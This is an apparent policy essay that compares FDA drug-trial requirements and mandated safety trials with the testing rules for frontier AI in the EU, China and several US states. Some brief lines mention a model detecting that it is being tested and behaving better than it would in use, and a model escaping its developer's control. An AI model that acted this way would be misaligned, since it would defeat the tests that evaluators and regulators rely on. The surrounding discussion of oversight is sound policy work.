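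A company that runs a single trial also has no backup if something goes wrong. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* gives the example of a 4% chance that a supply failure or sloppy practice ruins a trial's data. At that rate, the chance of losing the data from two independent trials is 0.16%. In September 2026, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials objected to how the FDA had developed and announced the policy.

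The policy may not last in its present form. The June draft is not binding, and the FDA has to consider public comments before it issues a final version. Prasad and Makary have both left their posts, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that the agency again had a temporary head. The 1997 law remains in place, so a future commissioner could ask for more or fewer trials without going back to Congress.

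### What the delay costs

Requiring trials keeps some good drugs from patients, as well as bad ones. Prasad and Makary put the cost of one pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years. Some drugs never reach the market because no company expects to earn back the cost of testing them. The patients those drugs would have helped are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug.

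The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure these losses in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He looked at how the number of new drugs had varied with the size of the market before 1962, then used that relationship to project about 41 new drugs a year afterward. Companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman used sales figures to estimate how much patients would have gained from the missing drugs.

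He then set this loss against the money that the law had saved patients from wasting on useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a drug once experience showed that it didn't work, so its sales should fall. Sales of drugs introduced before 1962 showed little sign of such a fall, and he concluded that the law had prevented little waste. Overall, he estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

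Later evidence suggests that he overestimated the loss. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold anyway, the extra regulation accounts for only the remaining halving. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also tightened its safety checks in those years.

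Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks weaker still. After 1962, the FDA asked expert panels to review whether the drugs it had allowed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone actually worked. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these for years, so falling sales were not a reliable test of whether a drug worked. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients, most of whom would have recovered anyway, cannot easily tell whether a drug helped.

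Patients wait for officials to review a trial as well as for the trial itself. In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and decisions became faster, though trials did not become shorter. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained at least 140,000 years of life from earlier access, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Unclear instructions also waste time. The FDA (2026) found that some companies were submitting more manufacturing data than it needed before a first human trial, and said that clearer requirements could save them six to twelve months.

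The acceptable delay depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which statistical standard would do patients the least harm, counting both useless drugs that pass and useful drugs that fail. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they would let a useless drug pass about 24 to 28% of the time, instead of the FDA's 2.5%. For prostate cancer, they would allow only 1.2 to 1.5%.

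The delay objection is therefore serious, but it applies only partly to AI. Peltzman compared gains and losses to the people who take a drug, so the same calculation for AI would leave out harm to people who don't use it, which is the main reason for testing. The harm from waiting also differs. A patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing to take while a trial runs, but somebody waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one and loses only the improvement. That loss could still be large for a scientist who needs the improvement to solve a problem.

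### How well the drug model fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list six conditions that make the FDA's system workable and conclude that frontier AI might not yet meet them. As of late 2026, how well frontier AI meets them varies a good deal by condition.

Regulators must be able to define the product. A pill contains the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so data from thousands of patients apply to the next patient. By contrast, a developer can retrain an AI model after the test, or a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Even an unchanged model can be a different product when its safety filters are off. A rule can specify an exact version and its safeguards, and list the changes that require a new test. But nobody can reliably predict which changes matter, so this condition is among the furthest from being met.

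A test just before release may also come too late for some of the dangers an AI model poses. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it is not sold, but a model that fails a test could still be stolen, and its developer may already be using it internally.

Regulators must also be able to identify the companies. This is easy at the frontier, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and the main US developers already have testing agreements with the federal government. It is harder for less advanced models. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion weights, scored lower on a standard test than a model from late 2023 with only 7 billion. As the cost of a given ability falls, more companies can develop it, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify it. A mandate aimed at the leading developers will cover new dangers when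 they first appear, but it won't cover everyone who can reproduce them later.

Carpenter and Ezell worry most about the condition that regulators know what might go wrong and how likely it is. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how often it leads to a transplant or death. AI researchers have made some progress here since 2024. Trials such as Zhang's can now measure how much a model helps novices with biology tasks. But they do not show how many people would try to build a weapon or how often they would succeed, and regulators need those numbers to estimate the risk. Nobody can run a trial for a danger that nobody has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on housing finance companies, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

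Another difficulty is that a model, unlike a pill, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

Outsiders must be able to see that testing takes place. They can see this with drug trials, which involve hospitals, ethics boards and a public registry. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone else knowing, and can drop the test if early results look bad. AI trials with human participants are a little harder to hide, because the developer has to recruit people. AI testing doesn't meet this condition now, but a law could change that fairly quickly by making developers register specified tests before they start.

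Regulators must also be able to see development happening. A company can hardly sell a new drug in secret, because doctors, pharmacies and insurers would have to take part. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of data centres could probably notice and report it. Using the finished model is easier to hide, especially inside the company that made it. A government also has little power over developers abroad, and Carpenter and Ezell think this matters more for AI than for drugs because the harm from a model can spread across borders.

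Finally, the industry must have a suitable structure. An industry with few companies is easier to supervise, and frontier AI has few. Its developers also release new models often, so they have at least as much reason as drug makers to stay on good terms with a regulator. But most people who use chatbots have no equivalent of the professionals who stand between a drug company and its customers. A doctor, for example, decides who gets a prescription and may notice when a patient reacts badly.

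### Whether AI can be made to fit

Carpenter and Ezell warn against treating these obstacles as permanent, because the drug industry also did not meet all the conditions when regulation began. Drug testing is visible partly because companies must tell the FDA before they test a new drug on people. The law also helps define what counts as a new drug. Regulated companies set up departments to deal with officials, and these produce much of the information officials need. A lighter rule, such as a duty to report tests, could start the same process for AI by helping officials learn which definitions work and which tests are informative.

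*Certified Safe* proposes a more ambitious answer, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission, and would have to agree on security measures, before training a model with more than some large amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would write a list of requirements for release and plan an experiment for each one. The developer would run these experiments after training. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which safeguards had to stay in place.

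This proposal deals fairly well with several of the conditions. Starting before training addresses theft and some hidden internal use, and tying approval to stated safeguards makes the product easier to define. It does less about unknown harms. An aircraft regulator can list requirements because engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash. *Certified Safe* describes demonstrating safety as perhaps the most troubling challenge. It urges governments and companies to improve evaluations, define what makes a model ready for release and learn to track computing power before they adopt the full scheme. The threshold would also need regular revision as smaller models catch up.

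The greatest weakness of learning by experience is the time it takes. American drug law took 56 years to move from inspection to proof of effectiveness, and disasters prompted the main steps. Carpenter and Ezell concede that after the worst AI harms, a government may not be able to recover and improve its rules.

However, a government can order its first experiment before all six conditions are met. Officials need a fairly complete list of what could go wrong before they can approve a model as safe, but they need less to order a trial of whether one version of a model helps novices grow a virus. They need to know who made the model, have access to that version, and have a way to measure how much it helps. Frontier AI already comes close to meeting these narrower requirements, though it is far from ready for a regulator that fully copies the FDA.

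## Trials that drug regulators ordered to settle one suspected harm

Approval trials can be too small or too short to detect a harm that is rare or slow to appear. When regulators suspect such a harm, they can order a trial to look for it. The FDA has done this for heart attacks in people taking diabetes drugs, deaths in people using asthma inhalers, and the dangers of taking opioid painkillers for years. These orders are the closest precedents for requiring an AI developer to test for one particular danger. The diabetes and asthma trials produced clear answers, but the main opioid trial had produced none by July 2025, nearly twelve years after the FDA ordered it.

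### Diabetes drugs and heart attacks

A company can win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowers blood sugar. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of one such drug, rosiglitazone, and found that it appeared to raise the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes, so a drug that lowers blood sugar but damages the heart could do more harm than good.

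The evidence against rosiglitazone later weakened, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. But the dispute had shown that the usual trials provided little evidence about heart risk. According to a review by the FDA (2018), the companies developing saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin had recorded only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events when officials examined the drugs in 2008. The trials were short, and most of the patients in them were at fairly low risk of heart disease.

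The FDA set out the new policy that December in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). It covered every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not the drug had shown any sign of harm. Before approval, a company had to compare cardiovascular events in patients who took the drug and patients who did not. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, which would make an 80% increase in risk implausible. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but generally had to run another trial to show that it was below 1.3. The document was formally advice, but the trial after approval was legally required.

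These limits determine how big a trial must be. Suppose half the patients take the drug, and d of the patients in the whole trial have a heart attack or another event that counts. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is then about 2/√d. The confidence interval ends 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. A harmless drug will often look slightly harmful by bad luck, so a company that wants a 90% chance of passing needs room for another 1.28 standard errors. If M is the limit, these two distances together must equal ln M, which gives:

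d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 610. Companies planned their trials around these numbers. The pre-approval trial of semaglutide had to continue until at least 122 events occurred, and *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* gives a target of about 611 for a trial of sitagliptin.

The formula sets the number of events a trial needs, not the number of patients, so companies recruited older people who already had heart disease. Ruling out a smaller increase in risk takes many more events, about 4,600 for a limit of 1.1. Even the limit of 1.3 leaves some doubt, because a drug that raised the risk by 10% would pass a 610-event trial about half the time.

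By October 2018 companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the policy, and none had found a higher risk of the main cardiovascular events. The table shows six of the trials. Most of the patient numbers and durations come from *Continued efforts to translate diabetes cardiovascular outcome trials into clinical practice*.

| Drug | Patients | Typical follow-up | Main events | Result for those events |
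|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 2.1 years | 1,222 | No increase |
| Alogliptin | 5,380 | 1.5 years | 621 | No increase |
| Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 2.1 years | 805 | No increase |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 3.8 years | 1,302 | Reduction |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 3.1 years | 772 | Reduction |
| Semaglutide | 3,297 | 2.1 years | 254 | Reduction |

The reductions were a surprise, since the FDA had asked companies only to rule out harm. In the semaglutide trial, 6.6% of patients on the drug had an event, against 8.9% on placebo. Wiki Journal Club's *SUSTAIN 6* gives a ratio of 0.74 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.95). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the trials led the FDA to approve empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular risk as well as blood sugar. Doctors learned of this benefit because the companies had to count heart attacks,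 strokes and deaths, and another trial that measured only blood sugar would not have shown it.

The trials also found harms that regulators had not ordered the companies to look for. More patients went into hospital with heart failure on saxagliptin than on placebo, and more had amputations on canagliflozin. These findings are harder to interpret, because a trial sized to answer one question may be too small to answer others. Alogliptin, a drug of the same type as saxagliptin, showed a similar rise in heart failure, but its shorter trial recorded too few cases to rule out chance. A 2022 review, *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*, concluded that the diabetes trials had enough statistical power for their main combined endpoint but not for all the separate outcomes.

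The trials took years to produce results. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* (Schnell, Rydén and colleagues, 2016) lists the saxagliptin trial as running from 2010 to 2013 and the liraglutide trial from 2010 to 2015.

After eight reassuring results, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether every new diabetes drug still needed this test. They voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring companies to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new drug, but members also stressed that the FDA should base orders for trials after approval on signs of risk in the earlier trials. The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 policy and instead calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug in the main trials, including at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease and 500 with chronic kidney disease. Officials can still require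 a minimum number of events if they have a specific concern.

The new minimum of 4,000 patient-years is much less demanding. Even if patients had events as often as in the liraglutide trial, it would produce only about 150 events among people taking the drug. That could reveal a large danger but would probably miss a benefit like liraglutide's. The FDA was right that the original suspicion no longer justified a large trial of every drug. Still, if it had ordered trials only for drugs that had shown signs of harm, it might never have learned that some of the others protect the heart.

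### Asthma inhalers

Long-acting beta-agonists relax the muscles around the airways. Companies introduced them in the 1990s, and suspicion that they increased deaths followed almost at once. In a British study of more than 25,000 people, asthma deaths were three times as common among those taking the beta-agonist salmeterol as among those taking an older drug, although *Beta-Adrenergic Agonists* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. An American trial of salmeterol stopped in 2003 after an early analysis found four times as many deaths on salmeterol as on placebo.

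Many patients, however, take a beta-agonist together with an inhaled steroid, which treats the inflammation behind the asthma. *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety* reports that pooled analyses of earlier trials disagreed on whether the steroid removed the danger. The FDA thought those trials had included too few patients to settle the question. Meanwhile, the combined inhalers carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about asthma deaths.

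In April 2011 the FDA (2011) ordered the manufacturers to run five trials. Four would each enrol 11,700 adults and adolescents, and the fifth 6,200 children aged 4 to 11. Researchers would assign patients at random to a steroid alone or a steroid with a beta-agonist, treat them for six months, and count those who died, needed a breathing tube or went into hospital because of asthma. The FDA expected the results in 2017.

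The adult trials had to rule out a doubling of risk, which requires about 88 events by the diabetes formula. They needed so many patients because fewer than 1% of people with asthma have such an event in six months. Only two of the roughly 35,000 adults and adolescents in the completed trials died of asthma, so a trial that counted only deaths would have needed about 1.5 million people to reach 88.

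The FDA also planned for the possibility that no single trial would be large enough to reveal much about the rarest events. Lim explains in *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)* that the companies ran separate trials of similar design, with joint committees to steer the trials, monitor the data and judge which events were due to asthma. This allowed the FDA to pool the results. The diabetes trials, by contrast, had differed in whom they enrolled and how long they lasted, so officials could not tell whether two drugs had different effects or their makers had just tested them differently.

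Three companies finished their trials, while Novartis withdrew its product from the US market and ended its trial early. The FDA (2017) reported results for 41,297 patients. Among adults and adolescents, 116 of 17,537 patients on the combination had a serious event, compared with 105 of 17,552 on a steroid alone. The risk ratio was 1.10, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.44. Patients on the combination had fewer ordinary asthma attacks.

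As the FDA acknowledged, this does not prove that adding a beta-agonist is harmless. But the upper end of the interval limits the harm to about 3 extra serious events per 1,000 adults over six months. In the trial of the inhaler Advair, the combination prevented attacks in about 20 patients per 1,000. The evidence for children is weaker. Their ratio was 1.29, and the interval reached 2.27, so a doubling of the risk remained possible. The trial passed because the FDA had set a looser limit of 2.7 for children.

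In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combined inhalers and kept it on beta-agonists sold alone. According to HCPLive's *Removal of FDA Warning on Asthma Inhalants Follows Manufacturers' Research*, officials found the evidence so consistent that they did not convene an advisory committee first. The decision came more than six years after the order, and the last company had submitted its results about three months after the deadline.

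### Opioids

Doctors prescribed opioids for chronic pain for many years without good evidence on long-term use. The FDA has said that it approved OxyContin, an extended-release opioid, without data supporting long-term use in many of the patient groups that later received it. By 2012 overdose deaths had risen alarmingly, and an FDA literature review found too little information about how often long-term patients became addicted or died.

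The FDA therefore issued five orders in 2013 to companies that sold extended-release and long-acting opioids, using a power it had gained in 2007. Four required observational studies or work on how to measure addiction and misuse. The fifth required a randomised trial to test whether long-term use makes patients more sensitive to pain (hyperalgesia). If it does, some patients may be taking increasing doses of a drug that is making their pain worse. The companies formed a consortium to do the work. In 2016, the FDA reissued the five orders as eleven so that it could track each study separately (McAninch, 2025, *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape*).

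The trial began in September 2016, three years after the order. The companies planned to enrol about 820 people with chronic back pain who had been taking high doses of opioids. Some would continue, and others would switch gradually to a placebo without knowing it. In 16 months only 32 patients were randomly assigned. At that rate, reaching the target would have taken about 34 years. The companies and the FDA agreed to stop the trial in January 2018.

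The Opioid Postmarketing Requirements Consortium's *Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) attributes much of the failure to changes in medical practice. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to avoid high doses, which reduced the number of eligible patients. Many of those still eligible did not want to join because they feared withdrawal and worse pain if they got the placebo, and some doctors told patients not to come back if they needed opioids after the trial. This is the companies' own account, and they had little to gain from a quick result on drugs they were already selling. But recruiting patients would have been hard in any case, since joining meant risking the loss of a medicine they depended on.

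The consortium's replacement design, from March 2022, starts everyone on extended-release morphine. Patients who do well on it continue for a total of 42 weeks, and researchers then randomly assign them to morphine or a placebo for ten weeks. This should make recruitment easier, but the trial would mainly test whether the drug still works after most of a year in people it helped at the start, with hyperalgesia as a secondary question. It would provide less evidence about everyone else who is prescribed the drug. The FDA told the companies that its interest had also shifted towards long-term effectiveness.

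The ten other studies are complete. The FDA (2025) published results from the two main ones in July. In one, which followed patients for a year after they began long-term use, about 1 to 6% newly met the criteria for addiction and about 22% began to misuse their prescriptions. In the other, which used insurance and death records, about 1.5 to 4% of patients had an overdose within five years, although researchers lost track of around 80% of the patients. The FDA responded by ordering new warnings on all opioid painkillers.

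These numbers are useful to a doctor and patient weighing a prescription. But neither study randomly assigned some patients to a different treatment, so neither can show how many of the addictions and overdoses the drugs caused, or whether pain relief made up for them. The campaign group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers in 2025 that there was still no data showing that long-term use was reasonably safe and effective. The randomised trial had not yet begun when the new warnings came out.

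### How often companies finish the studies

Orders like these are common, and many take a long time to fulfil. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg (2014) followed the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 and found that companies had met 26 of 85 commitments to further study (31%) after five years. Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2017) found a higher completion rate among 614 studies that the FDA had required or agreed with companies in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed a little over half of them and had not started about a fifth.

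These completion rates are a poor guide to how much regulators learn. The asthma trials settled their question, yet most would have counted as unfinished after five years. The opioid companies have completed ten of their eleven studies, but not the only randomised trial. Eight of the ten were supporting studies, such as checks on whether a questionnaire measured misuse accurately. A regulator that reports completion rates should also report how many of its original questions now have answers.

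Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a study after approval when it knows of a serious risk, sees signs of one or has data suggesting that one may exist. A 2018 law on opioids made clear that it can also do so when it doubts that a drug keeps working. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the trial meant to confirm a drug's benefit be under way before the drug is approved early on a surrogate endpoint. Companies must report on the trial's progress about twice a year.

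The FDA's penalties for ignoring an order are weaker. Under the 2007 law, fines cannot exceed $10 million in a single proceeding, while one pivotal trial can easily cost three times that. The FDA could declare the drug illegal to sell, but it will hesitate to take a medicine away from patients over a late study.

### Why some orders produced answers

Stronger penalties alone would not have rescued the opioid trial, because companies cannot force patients to enrol. The asthma trials required much less of patients, who all received a steroid and so did not have to give up treatment. In the diabetes trials, patients on a placebo could still take other drugs to lower their blood sugar. An AI trial comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet should also attract volunteers, since neither group gives up anything it depends on.

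The companies also had different incentives to finish their trials. A diabetes company needed good data to sell its drug, and an asthma company could hope to remove a long-standing warning from its product. An opioid company could keep selling while it waited, and a result might only hurt sales. A regulator can create a better incentive by putting a temporary warning or restriction on a product and promising to lift it if a trial goes well. For an AI model, the restriction could limit who may use the riskiest capabilities until the developer has tested them.

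Both successful orders also set a numerical test, so everyone knew before the trials started which events counted and how large an increase the companies had to rule out. The opioid trial's aim changed from measuring hyperalgesia, which has no agreed diagnosis, to testing whether patients did better after stopping opioids, and then to testing whether the drugs still worked after most of a year. Some of this flexibility was sensible, but each change required new protocols and more negotiation, while doctors were changing how they prescribed.

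AI developers would have far less time to complete a trial than any of these companies. Asthma inhalers were still much the same products when the trials ended six years after the order, but a frontier model may be obsolete within months. If a regulator and developers spent three years agreeing on a design, as the FDA and the opioid companies did, they would end up testing a model that hardly anyone still used. The regulator would do better to settle the endpoint, the limit and a common design in advance and apply them to each new model.

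## What AI laws and bills require developers to test

No major AI law in force in December 2026 requires every new frontier model to undergo the same trial for a catastrophic risk, with the same endpoint and limit. China sets test questions and pass marks, but mainly to keep forbidden content out of chatbots' answers. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models but lets them choose most of the tests. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans. A Massachusetts bill would go further and require an independent evaluation at least every 120 days.

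The four states use nearly the same definitions. In the table, a "large developer" is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

| Rule and status | Who is covered | What triggers a test | What must be tested | Who runs it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that the European Commission designates | Putting a model on the EU market | Systemic risks | The developer, often with outside evaluators; officials may also test | Duty to reduce risks; possible fines, restrictions or recall |
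| Chinese standard, in force | Generative AI services open to the public | Registration before launch | Answers to questions on 31 listed risks | The company or an assessor it hires | No launch without registration |
| California's SB 53, in force, and New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | The developer's own safety plan | Whatever the plan promises | The developer | Published summaries; fines for breaking the plan |
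| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large developers | The calendar: once a year | Compliance with the law and the plan | An independent auditor | Published findings |
| Massachusetts Senate provision, under negotiation | Large developers | The calendar: at least every 120 days | Every type of catastrophic risk | An independent evaluator | Public report; no power to halt development |
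| US federal framework, voluntary | Developers that agree to take part | Agreement before release | Hacking ability | Government testers, with the developer's consent | Nothing fixed in advance |

### The European Union and China

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk". Developers must use up-to-date methods and try to make the model misbehave. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

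Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code lists human uplift studies as one suitable method, alongside question sets, simulations and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It doesn't require an uplift study, so a developer could probably satisfy the code without studying novices in a laboratory.

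Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it weakens the rule in the areas where qualified evaluators are hardest to find.

Unlike any American state, the EU also has the power to evaluate a model itself. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can do this when the developer's documents do not show whether the model complies, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then make the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever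 is higher. Officials can therefore test for things the developer did not, though they need the staff and money to do so.

China's rules are much more specific about the test. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must assess it and register it with the authorities before launch. A technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, sets out the assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them about content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least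 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

When the numbers are set in advance, everyone knows what counts as a pass, and the limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The sample is also big enough to separate good models from slightly worse ones. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing a 1,000-question test, compared with about 3% for a model that gives them 88% of the time.

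The same format would work poorly for catastrophic risks. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude answers, but one complete and correct set of instructions for a weapon could be enough to cause catastrophic harm. The company also writes its own question bank, so it can train the model on similar questions. A regulator could publish a pass mark in advance, as China does, but it would need to measure a different outcome and use questions the developer had not seen.

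### Safety plans and audits in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). A large developer must publish a plan explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, follow that plan, and summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. A voluntary test therefore becomes binding once the developer writes it into the plan. This is useful, but it gives a cautious company a reason to commit to less testing.

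Earlier versions of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act went further by requiring audits. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that SB 53's supporters had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, which was then removed during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

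Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and another trade group opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards.

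The trade groups' concern about standards was reasonable. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but an auditor can calculate selection rates from a company's records. There is no equally simple figure for the risk of a pandemic. But the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, and checking compliance requires less scientific agreement than judging whether a model is safe.

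AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three laws by arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing test questions into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to test for a named danger, because a legislature can name the danger and let an agency or evaluator update the test method.

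New York is also preparing to test models itself. Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, reported in November that a state research centre would independently check AI companies' work. The centre can study any publicly available model, but it would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access to study one before release.

### The Massachusetts provision

The Massachusetts Senate added compulsory evaluations to an economic development bill in July 2026 through amendment 471, set out in *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The main text, in *Senate No. 3178*, largely copies California's law.

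The provision covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
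- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

California and New York define the risk the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which calls "expert-level assistance" a relatively high standard.

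The Massachusetts definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. An evaluator therefore has to judge marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what people could find with, for example, a search engine. However, information from another AI model does not count as already available, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

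The developer must first publish a risk report, then update it at least every 180 days. The report has to describe the dangers the developer tracks, what its models can do, and how much risk remains after its safeguards. It must include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

The developer must engage an independent evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report, and an evaluation must take place at least every 120 days, even without a new report. The evaluator assesses every type of catastrophic risk and how far the models can automate AI research. It also reviews the developer's report and states whether it disagrees with any of the claims, including the overall level of risk.

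The developer must give the evaluator unredacted documents and access to its most capable frontier models, and must answer relevant questions reasonably. It may impose security measures, such as making the evaluator work on the developer's premises or limiting note-taking. The evaluator publishes a version of its report within 30 days of delivering the report to the developer. Redactions are allowed only for a few reasons, including trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The evaluator must be financially independent of the developer, although the developer may pay it a market rate.

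The Massachusetts Senate's press release *Economic Development Bill* (2026) calls all this "in-depth, independent safety testing". The bill's text names the risks to assess and gives the evaluator the access needed for testing, but it doesn't require any particular experiment. One evaluator might recruit novices for a laboratory trial, while another might run automated questions and read the company's files. Each would have to publish its methods, so readers could at least see which approach it took. No other American state has come closer to mandating an experiment for catastrophic risk, but the provision lets the evaluator hired by the developer choose the endpoint and the limit.

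The timetable will influence that choice, because an eight-week trial takes up nearly half of a 120-day cycle, not counting the time needed to recruit participants and analyse the results. Evaluators will be tempted to use quicker tests unless they have a standard design and a pool of volunteers ready.

A bad result would not stop a release. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The attorney general could sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But amendment 471 leaves the main text's penalty clause unchanged, and that clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken safety plans without mentioning missed evaluations. A developer that skipped an evaluation might still face a penalty for failing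 to publish a link to the evaluator's report. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding a line about missed evaluations to the clause.

The provision may never become law. The House had passed its own version of the bill, without rules on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2. Six legislators, three from each chamber, began negotiating a common text in a conference committee on 30 July and were still negotiating on 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill expires if both chambers do not pass a final version by 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, would also have to agree.

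Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations* that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then under negotiation. Even if this one passes, negotiators could first drop the AI provisions to save the rest of the bill. The evaluations are due to begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualify, and if the chambers agree only at the deadline, that date will have passed before the bill becomes law.

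### Where the companies stand

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts provision and called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI and Google oppose it. OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and the provision's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, on 18 and 19 August to ask that Massachusetts copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

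OpenAI argues that frequent reviews would delay models that help defend computer systems, leaving people more exposed to the attacks that legislators fear. Amendment 471 does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would be indirect. Engineers who help an evaluator cannot work on the release at the same time, and a company might choose to hold a model back until a report is out. These delays are real, but much smaller than those from a rule that requires approval before release.

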